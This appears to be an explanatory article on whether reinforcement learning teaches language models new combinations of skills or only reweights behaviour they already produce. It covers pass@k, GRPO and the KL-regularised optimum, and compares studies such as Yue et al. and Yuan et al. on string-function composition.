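# Can reinforcement learning teach language models combinations of skills they almost never produce?

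## Why combinations of skills are improbable, and how reinforcement learning trains on them

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as the main driver of recent progress on mathematics and programming problems.

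Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more dependably. Tasks that combine several simple skills are useful for studying this question because an experimenter can measure performance on the individual skills and on the combination separately, and the results often differ greatly.

### How a model samples an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It stops when it draws a special token that ends the answer. A complete answer sampled this way, including the reasoning, is called a rollout.

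The probability of a whole rollout follows from the chain rule of probability, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, takes as its starting point. For a prompt x and tokens y1 to yT:

P(y1, …, yT | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

Each factor is the conditional probability of the next token, given the prompt and everything the model has already written. The rule is exact, and it remains exact when we group tokens into steps. Grouping is useful here because grammar or format nearly determines many of the tokens in a piece of reasoning, so the product depends mostly on the few places where the model could plausibly go wrong.

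### Atomic skills and composites

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave meaningless names to 25 short functions that transform strings of characters, so that a model could not guess what they do. For example, `func_16` deletes consecutive repeats of a character, so `aab` becomes `ab`, and `func_15` wraps each character in quotation marks, so `ab` becomes `«a»«b»`. Predicting the output of one such function is an atomic skill, meaning that the experiment treats it as a single, indivisible operation.

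Below, f stands for `func_15` and g for `func_16`. The task f(g(x)) is a composite, meaning that it requires several atomic skills, each using the result of another. For the input `aab`, the model must first apply g to get `ab` and then apply f to get `«a»«b»`. In the reverse order, g(f(`aab`)) gives `«a»«a»«b»`, because the quotation marks separate the two a's and g has no repeats to delete. So a model can compute each function correctly on its own and still fail the composite, for instance by applying them in the wrong order or stopping after one.

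He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, draw the same line with lists. Inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3] is atomic. Their composite version asks the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Each position refers to the list as the previous instruction left it, so one slip corrupts everything downstream. (Counting from zero, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3].)

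Experimenters choose what counts as an atomic skill. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) treat an entire grade-school word problem as one atomic skill and chain problems together so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a task consists of ten choices in a row. Only one option is right each time, and the model picks it with probability 0.1 provided that all its earlier choices were right. The probability of a fully correct rollout is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10^-10: one in ten billion. (If several routes led to a correct answer, their probabilities would add up. Here there is only one.)

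The standard way to ask what a model could reach with luck is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single rollout succeeds with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k times p is far below 1, this is very nearly k times p. For the ten-step task, pass@1024 is therefore about 10^-7, and an even chance of seeing one success would take roughly seven billion rollouts. The result is extremely sensitive to the reliability of each step:

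| Probability of each choice | All ten correct | pass@1024 | At least one success in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | about 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 6 × 10^-6 | 0.006 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| 0.1 | 10^-10 | 10^-7 | 8 × 10^-10 |

The example stipulates its conditional probabilities. In a real experiment one cannot obtain them by testing each skill alone and multiplying, and the error can be large. The model that Motwani and colleagues started from solved 82.79% of single word problems. If mistakes were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains. It solved 35.06% and 20.07%. Motwani and colleagues put the gap down to abilities that only chains call for, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and they write the probability of still being on track after step j as

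s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

where p is the reliability of the atomic skill and σ_j is the extra reliability that step j of a chain demands. With every σ equal to 1 this reduces to plain multiplication. Composites can thus be rarer than the atomic scores suggest, even when those scores are close to perfect.

Finite sampling also cannot distinguish zero probability from very small probability, as Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths*. If 1,024 rollouts contain no success, the true rate might be zero or 10^-10, and even a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would produce no successes about 36% of the time. A positive probability does not prove much by itself either, since Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of samples, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Some samplers do give certain rollouts a probability of exactly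 zero. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) let their model draw only from its five most probable tokens at each step, so a rollout that needs the sixth cannot occur until training changes the ranking.

### Outcome reward and GRPO

The starting model is the model at the point when reinforcement learning begins. Papers often call it the base model, whether or not it has been fine-tuned after pretraining. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, while Yuan and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on all 25 string functions. A claim that "the base model could not do this" would therefore describe a pretrained model in the first case and a fine-tuned model in the second.

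Most of these experiments use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct and is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for keeping to the required format.) An outcome reward is easy to compute, since a program can compare the answer with the known solution, and it doesn't restrict how the model reasons. But it gives no partial credit. In the ten-step task, a model that makes nine right choices and then a wrong one gets the same reward as if all ten were wrong.

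The usual algorithm for learning from such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows.

1. Take one prompt and sample a group of G rollouts from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 16, Abdulsalam and colleagues 4.
2. Score each rollout, which gives rewards r_1 to r_G.
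3. Convert each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout did than its group: A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Assign A_i to every token in rollout i. Then adjust the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative one less probable.

The last step usually includes a limit called clipping. At the common setting of 0.2, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a fifth. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at 0.01, which would get to 0.012. These increases compound, so 25 of them would take the same token past 0.9.

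Abdulsalam and colleagues derive the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. If n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure gets −√(n/(G − n)). In a group of 8 with four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. With only one success, that success gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare within its group, which seems helpful for learning improbable composites.

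If all eight rollouts fail, however, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator of every advantage 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The prompt then contributes nothing to the update. The same is true when every rollout succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model almost never solves within a group the "dead zone". DAPO discards all-fail and all-success groups and samples more prompts until its batch is full. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it also tends to drop the hardest prompts from training.

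The probability that a group of 8 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8 (the pass@k formula with k = 8), or about 8p when p is small. For the ten-step task, that is 8 × 10^-10. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, about 5.3 million in total. If DeepSeek had used all of them on the ten-step task, with the model still at its starting probabilities, the chance of even one success would have been about 1 in 1,900.

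Larger groups of rollouts help only in proportion to their size, while each further step in the chain multiplies the difficulty. Adding one choice that the model gets right with probability 0.1 means ten times as many rollouts are needed. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) works out an easier case, a chain of H choices with two equally likely options each. The first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, which here is 2^H, and the learner gets no signal until then.

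Qu trained three small models to near-perfect accuracy on two string operations but gave them no examples that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined them, in 64 attempts each. After 150 GRPO updates, two of the models still solved none. The third improved, and its training logs showed that it had occasionally solved one of the training prompts.

### Rejection fine-tuning, the usual comparison

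Experimenters often compare reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning (RFT) to find out whether reinforcement learning does anything special. RFT samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The original form takes all its samples from the starting model, while the online form, which *DeepSeekMath* also tested, takes them from the current model as training proceeds. Both forms need the same answer checker as GRPO and can use the same prompts, so a difference in results is hard to attribute to the data.

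*DeepSeekMath* points out that RFT reinforces every correct answer equally and does not penalise wrong ones. Suppose a group of 8 rollouts has two successes, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. RFT reinforces the whole successful rollout, including the invalid step. GRPO weights the step by +1.73 once and −0.58 five times, so the net effect is to make it less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that the two methods are otherwise similar, because with unlimited samples and very small updates, online RFT would move the model in the same direction as a plain policy gradient, the basic rule from which GRPO descends. Any advantage of GRPO over online RFT must therefore come from the effects of finite groups and repeated updates, and the use of failures is the obvious candidate.

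On the ten-step task, the difference between RFT and GRPO doesn't matter at first, because both learn only from the model's own samples and none of those are correct. RFT has no correct answers to imitate, and GRPO has none to compare with the incorrect ones.

A chain of ten choices, each with a 0.1 probability of being right, succeeds with probability 10^-10, even though no single choice is especially unlikely. If each probability rose to 0.9, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time. Reinforcement learning reinforces only behaviour the model samples, and the model would almost never sample the full chain at first. But it would not need to if it could earn rewards that bear on a few choices at a time, for example by training on short chains before long ones. Even if this made the full chain common, it would leave open whether the model had learned something new or was only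 doing reliably what it could, in principle, already do.

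## The case that reinforcement learning only reweights what the model could already produce

One view is that reinforcement learning only reweights the answers a model could already give, changing how often it gives them without adding any new way of solving problems. Yue and colleagues defend a strong version of this view. They conclude that every reasoning path their trained models use already exists in the starting model's sampling distribution, so the starting model sets an upper bound on what training can achieve. If so, training could make a model succeed regularly at a combination of skills only if it already succeeded occasionally.

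A mathematical argument and a good deal of experimental evidence support this view. But the mathematical argument limits reinforcement learning much less than the view's defenders might want.

### The best possible reweighting

Many training runs maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x, let old(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, let new(y|x) be the same probability after training, and let r(y) be the reward. Training then tries to maximise

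(average of r(y) under new) − β × KL(new ‖ old)

where KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y|x) × log[new(y|x) / old(y|x)], with the sum running over all answers. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the starting model. Three steps give the optimum.

1. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm. The whole objective becomes −β × Σ new(y|x) × log[new(y|x) / (old(y|x) exp(r(y)/β))].
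2. The expression old(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution: best(y|x) = old(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(new ‖ best). The first term doesn't depend on new. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at new = best.

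Under ideal training of this kind, new(y|x) is proportional to old(y|x) × exp(r(y)/β). If the old model gives an answer zero probability, the new model does too, however large the reward.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, that factor is e^20, or about 485 million. If the starting model succeeds with probability 10^-9, its odds rise from about 10^-9 to 0.485, which is a probability of about 0.33. The probability of success on the ten-step task from the previous section would rise from 10^-10 to about 0.046. At β = 0.01, the factor is e^100, enough to make success nearly certain even from a starting probability of 10^-40.

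So the formula does not rule out making rare combinations of skills common. It describes the optimal distribution, not whether an algorithm can reach it from samples. An ordinary language model gives every finite string some positive probability, so the practical limit is what training can sample. At a success probability of 10^-9, only about one in 125 million groups of eight rollouts would contain a success for GRPO to learn from.

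*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum for 0/1 rewards and draws two further conclusions from it. The probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so correct answers keep their relative frequencies. The chance of success in a single rollout also never goes down, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. Yet the best-known evidence for the reweighting view is that pass@k does fall at large k. Ideal reweighting cannot explain that fall, so something else must be affecting real training runs.

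### The starting model catches up when it gets enough attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same number of attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO, along with two publicly released models that had done well on hard competition problems. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others, including AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems with images.

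The pattern was much the same everywhere. The trained model scored higher at k = 1, but its lead shrank as k grew, and the starting model eventually overtook it. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Their own training run shows the two measures moving in opposite directions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems and held out 821 others for testing (all figures are percentages):

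| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The gain at pass@1 is large and the loss at pass@256 is modest. Most of the loss on test problems came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but had nearly stopped improving on the test problems, which looks like overfitting. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six scored slightly above the starting model at pass@256 on the easier MATH500 benchmark, and three matched or slightly beat it on the harder test problems. It is safer to conclude from these numbers that training added very little at large k than that it always reduces performance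 there.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On a set of consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model. The starting model gave the trained model's answers perplexities similar to the lower ones among its own answers, so they inferred that the starting model was highly likely to produce such answers itself.

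That inference is weak for composites, because perplexity is an average over tokens, whereas a rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the ten-step task's choices are ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and the model is certain of the other 990. The answer's perplexity is about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, yet the model would almost never write it. On the reweighting side, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a finding that reinforcement learning alters only 1–4% of tokens, always in favour of one of the starting model's five most probable alternatives. The same caution applies to this finding, because making a long chain common would take only small changes at a few tokens.

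Distillation trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its starting model at every k tested, so the limit seen with reinforcement learning doesn't come from the model's size or architecture. Yue and colleagues suggest that the problem is exploration. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning feasible because it leads the model to write sensible attempts that sometimes earn reward. But it also keeps attempts close to what the model already does, and those that stray far are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

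### What training amplifies when the pretraining data are known

The companies behind Qwen and LLaMA have not published their full pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check whether a behaviour that appears during reinforcement learning was already in that data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. Three of the datasets contained worked solutions in recognisable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 0/1 reward and tracked which style the models used.

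A small model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style within the first pass over the training problems. Most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

The winning style was usually the most accurate one, but there were exceptions. In one mixture, 62% of the model's initial answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% followed TinyGSM, and training converged on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions barely changed and TinyGSM was still more accurate, yet training converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy dropped. The larger model, pretrained on all three datasets, converged on prose, which had been its rarest style. Reinforcement learning clearly selected among styles the models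 had learned in pretraining, but one could not have predicted the winning style from frequency or accuracy alone.

Pretraining also affected how much the improvement carried over to harder problems. After training on GSM8K, the three larger models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points on MATH-500, from starting scores of 33–35%. A model whose only worked solutions in pretraining came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems resembling those in MATH-500, so this fits the idea that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

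*Echo Chamber* provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours, but it mostly tracks style. A model that settles on writing code may also have learned to combine operations it had never combined before, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this. On recent AIME problems, the larger models barely improved at pass@1 or under majority voting, but their pass@64 rose, which suggests that training did not simply narrow the range of their outputs.

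Findings on the KL penalty also conflict. When Zhao and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some of its other styles and its pass@64 held steady, as expected from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. But when Yue and colleagues compared a coefficient of 0.001 with no penalty, the model trained with the penalty had a similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128. The two studies used different models and algorithms, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

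### Problems gained and problems lost

An average such as pass@256 doesn't change if training makes a model fail ten problems it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted each problem by whether only the starting model, only the trained model, both or neither produced at least one correct answer. They call the set of problems a model solves at least once its "empirical support."

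Their main test case was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for unusually long, with measures to keep its answers varied. This should have been a favourable case for new abilities. With 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, the second version of ProRL gave these results on 3,404 questions:

| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
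|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Losses also outnumbered gains in the other seven comparisons in the study, sometimes narrowly. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23.

These counts leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that Wu and colleagues analysed separately. Some of its puzzles look much more like composites. In one, the model must colour a graph with 20 vertices, which takes many small decisions that have to fit together. The starting model solved none of these puzzles in one or two attempts, about 76% within 2,048 and 90% within 4,096. The first version of ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt. On another puzzle type, `boxnet`, the trained model was still ahead at 16,384 attempts, solving 49% compared with the starting model's 35%.

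Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for such gains. The starting model may be able to perform each operation but rarely get them all right in one answer, so rewarding the occasional full success makes the operations work together more reliably. Or the model may have just learned the answer format, since ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym. They tried to limit the second effect by clarifying the instructions and accepting more formats, but did not test the two explanations against each other. In the first explanation, reweighting makes a rare combination of skills common. The graph-colouring numbers fit this well, because the starting model could already do the task, though too rarely for anyone to notice in ordinary use.

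Finite sampling cannot distinguish a success probability of zero from a very small one. A question that the model solves only after training may therefore have been solvable before, and one that it solves only before training may just have become less likely to be solved. Even after 8,192 failed attempts at a question, the 95% upper bound on the success probability is about 1 in 2,700.

It is unclear why training loses some questions the starting model could solve, since ideal reweighting would lose none. Real training uses small samples and changes weights that all questions share, so a correct but rare solution can become less likely while the model improves on something else. Wu and colleagues showed that these losses are not inevitable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates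 worked solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave the better pass@1 (41% against 36%). With 256 attempts, however, it reached only 55%, compared with 63% for the starting model and 67% for supervised fine-tuning.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training exploits what already works and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training explores and can widen it. One of Wu and colleagues' runs showed the opposite pattern, with pass@256 on AIME 2025 rising from 70% to 73% at some intermediate checkpoints and ending at 67%. These differences amount to one or two problems out of 30, so the run hardly refutes the proposal, but it doesn't support the idea that more training is enough to widen coverage.

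### Are the starting model's successes just lucky?

All of this evidence is based on checking only the final answer, so some of the successes in a thousand attempts could be accidents. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme example of how pass@k can mislead when k is large. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts. They propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On harder versions of five types of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 23% after GRPO. At a threshold of four fifths, the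 figures were 1% and 12%. The warning about large k is fair, but the reweighting view also predicts that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, go further and argue that lucky answers account for the crossing curves. In one example, an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the starting model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, made another mistake about where its diagonals meet, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had another language model judge each one three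 times.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, two other mathematics benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues put most weight on AIME 2025 because the competition took place after the starting model's training data ended.

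They also give a theorem about why rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability a, and invalid reasoning with a lower probability b. If a share p of the rollouts reason validly and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in large groups the average GRPO advantage is (1 − p)(a − b)/σ for valid reasoning and −p(a − b)/σ for invalid reasoning. The first is positive and the second negative, so updates favour valid reasoning on average. This is consistent with the reweighting view, because the theorem concerns valid reasoning that the model already samples. If p is zero, the update has no valid reasoning to favour.

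Yue and colleagues had anticipated the worry about luck and checked solutions by hand. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky answers should be most common, and read every solution with a correct answer. The starting model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally guess without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the starting model had a valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check of a random sample, in which valid reasoning supported most correct answers. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck accounts for only part of the starting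 model's score.

The automatic judge is a bigger problem for CoT-Pass@K. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Two larger judges were no better at detecting these errors.

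The judge may still catch the worst cases, since a single wrong number in a long solution is a subtler flaw than mistaking a rhombus for a square. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that CoT-Pass@k differs from pass@k by 19.7 points on average on the older Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points on newer ones. The gap that Wen and colleagues measured probably does show that the trained model's solutions look better to a judge, but it is unclear how much of the gap reflects valid reasoning. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) similarly reports that on GSM8K, reinforcement learning made the steps of a solution more consistent with each other, which is not enough to make the whole argument valid.

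Programming avoids most of this difficulty, because a program has to pass a set of tests and is unlikely to do so by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in programming. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting case, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting advantage over the starting model on a later version of LiveCodeBench. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model and its starting model 2,048 attempts per problem on that version, the starting model solved 64.1% and the trained model 63.4%, a difference of one problem.

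## The case that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining old ones

The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills, as long as these are combinations of skills it already has. The main evidence for this view is the experiment by Yuan and colleagues with meaninglessly named string functions. They object that the pass@k evidence for reweighting comes from benchmarks where the starting model can already solve most problems given enough attempts. Training on such problems does little to teach a model anything new, because its old methods already earn reward. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues contrast such training with that of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from scratch and came to beat human experts.

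They define new skills as "novel reasoning strategies" that let a model solve problems it previously couldn't by systematically combining existing capabilities. Their RL Compositionality Hypothesis is that once a model has learned the atomic skills for a task by predicting text, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them into more complex skills, provided that the training problems reward combining. The idea comes from the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire new skills by combining ones they already have and then internalising the result.

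On this definition, a skill can be new even if the model already had every skill it combines. Someone who holds the reweighting view could accept that and still ask whether the model was really unable to solve the problems before reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the functions first and the combinations second

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly because other researchers had found that its pretraining was less likely to have included the test material. The 25 functions include removing a string's vowels, doubling every character, rotating the string and interleaving it with another. A problem's level is the number of functions it combines, so `func_16(x)` is Level 1 and `func_15(func_16(x))` is Level 2.

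Training had two stages:

1. **Single functions.** The model answered 50,000 Level 1 problems ten times each, with the function's Python definition in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues dropped the problems it always got right and kept its correct answers to the others, about 116,000 in all. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so it had to memorise what each name stood for.
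2. **Combinations.** From here on, the model saw only the names. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one set and tested on combinations from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had never practised combining those particular ones.

The second stage used 50,000 problems, which were either all Level 1, all Level 2, or half of each. Training used GRPO with the changes from DAPO, 16 rollouts per problem, an outcome reward, and no KL penalty. The test had 256 problems at each level from 1 to 8.

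### Practice on pairs carries over to longer chains

Training on Level 1 alone brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero at Levels 3 to 6. When the training problems included Level 2, the model also improved on longer combinations than any it had trained on. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, with a smaller gain at Level 5.

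So practising the parts was not enough, but practising pairs helped with triples and quadruples. Similarly, He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single operations did not reliably carry over to combined ones, whereas training on combined operations helped with both. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, models that had practised two skills separately usually could not solve problems requiring both. Based on their own result, Yuan and colleagues attribute these failures to training that did not reward combining the skills.

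Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, ran their own version of the experiment with 24 of the functions. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-function problems, then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either atomic tasks or three-function problems. On unseen four-function problems, the model scored 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on atomic tasks, and 42.6% after training on three-function problems. These results support the claim that the choice of training problems matters a great deal. They can't show that reinforcement learning gets a model to start combining functions, because this model had already seen thorough demonstrations during fine-tuning.

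Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same Level 2 problems, sampling from the latest version of the model in each round.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Level 1 | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

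(The figure of 5% for Level 3 before training may be an early point on the training curve. Elsewhere the paper counts the rejection fine-tuning result as a slight improvement, which would put the starting model below 2.6%.)

They conclude that reinforcement learning is itself a key ingredient, in addition to the right problems. One possible reason is that an incomplete solution sometimes gives the correct string. Several of the 25 functions often leave a short random string unchanged, so a model that overlooks one of them can still get the right answer. For example, one deletes consecutive repeats, another removes anything that isn't a letter, and a third reverses the order of words, which does nothing to a single word. Rejection fine-tuning only reinforces the habit of overlooking these functions, whereas GRPO can also penalise it when it causes failures on other problems.

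However, the comparison tested only one setup for rejection fine-tuning. Its learning rate was 20 times higher than the one for reinforcement learning, and its batch size was different. Better tuning might have improved its results, though the gap was large.

### The "reranking illusion"

Yuan and colleagues then repeated the test that had supported the reweighting view, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. At Levels 1 and 2, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found on mathematics benchmarks, but the lead widened from Level 3 upwards. At Level 5, the model trained on Levels 1 and 2 led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. A model trained only on Level 1 stayed close to the starting model at almost every level, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference.

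They call the usual interpretation of shrinking gaps the "reranking illusion". Benchmarks mix easy and hard problems and different kinds of skill, so an average score can hide a new skill. Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. Given 1,024 attempts at each, the starting model solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. Training teaches it to solve four of the hard problems, but its answers also become less varied, and it now misses five of the easy ones. The overall score falls from 90% to 89%, even though the model has learned a new skill.

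This shows how an average could hide a new skill, but not that it did so in the earlier studies. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by counting gains and losses question by question, and they still found more losses than gains. If the averages had been hiding many new skills, that count should have revealed more of them.

The other half of the argument is stronger. Yuan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning provides little incentive to learn a skill when the starting model already does well without it. The results of Kong and colleagues fit this. Reinforcement learning raised their fine-tuned model's score from 83% to 98% on three-function combinations that had appeared in training, and from 22% to 55% on unseen combinations of the same length. A benchmark of familiar problems would have missed most of the improvement.

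If the model had a 4% chance of success on every Level 5 problem, it would solve practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. In fact it failed all 1,024 attempts on most of them, so its successes must have been concentrated on the others. Perhaps it had learned to follow nested functions in general but could not apply certain functions accurately enough.

### From ignoring functions to misapplying them

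Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to sort answers to Level 3 problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers left out the combination altogether, for instance by analysing only one function. More than 35% were wrong about how the functions fitted together. The proportions were similar after rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 and after reinforcement learning on Level 1.

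After reinforcement learning on Level 2, 28.1% of answers were correct and none ignored the combination. The most common failure, at 55%, was now an atomic error, where the model handled the functions in a suitable order but got one function's result wrong.

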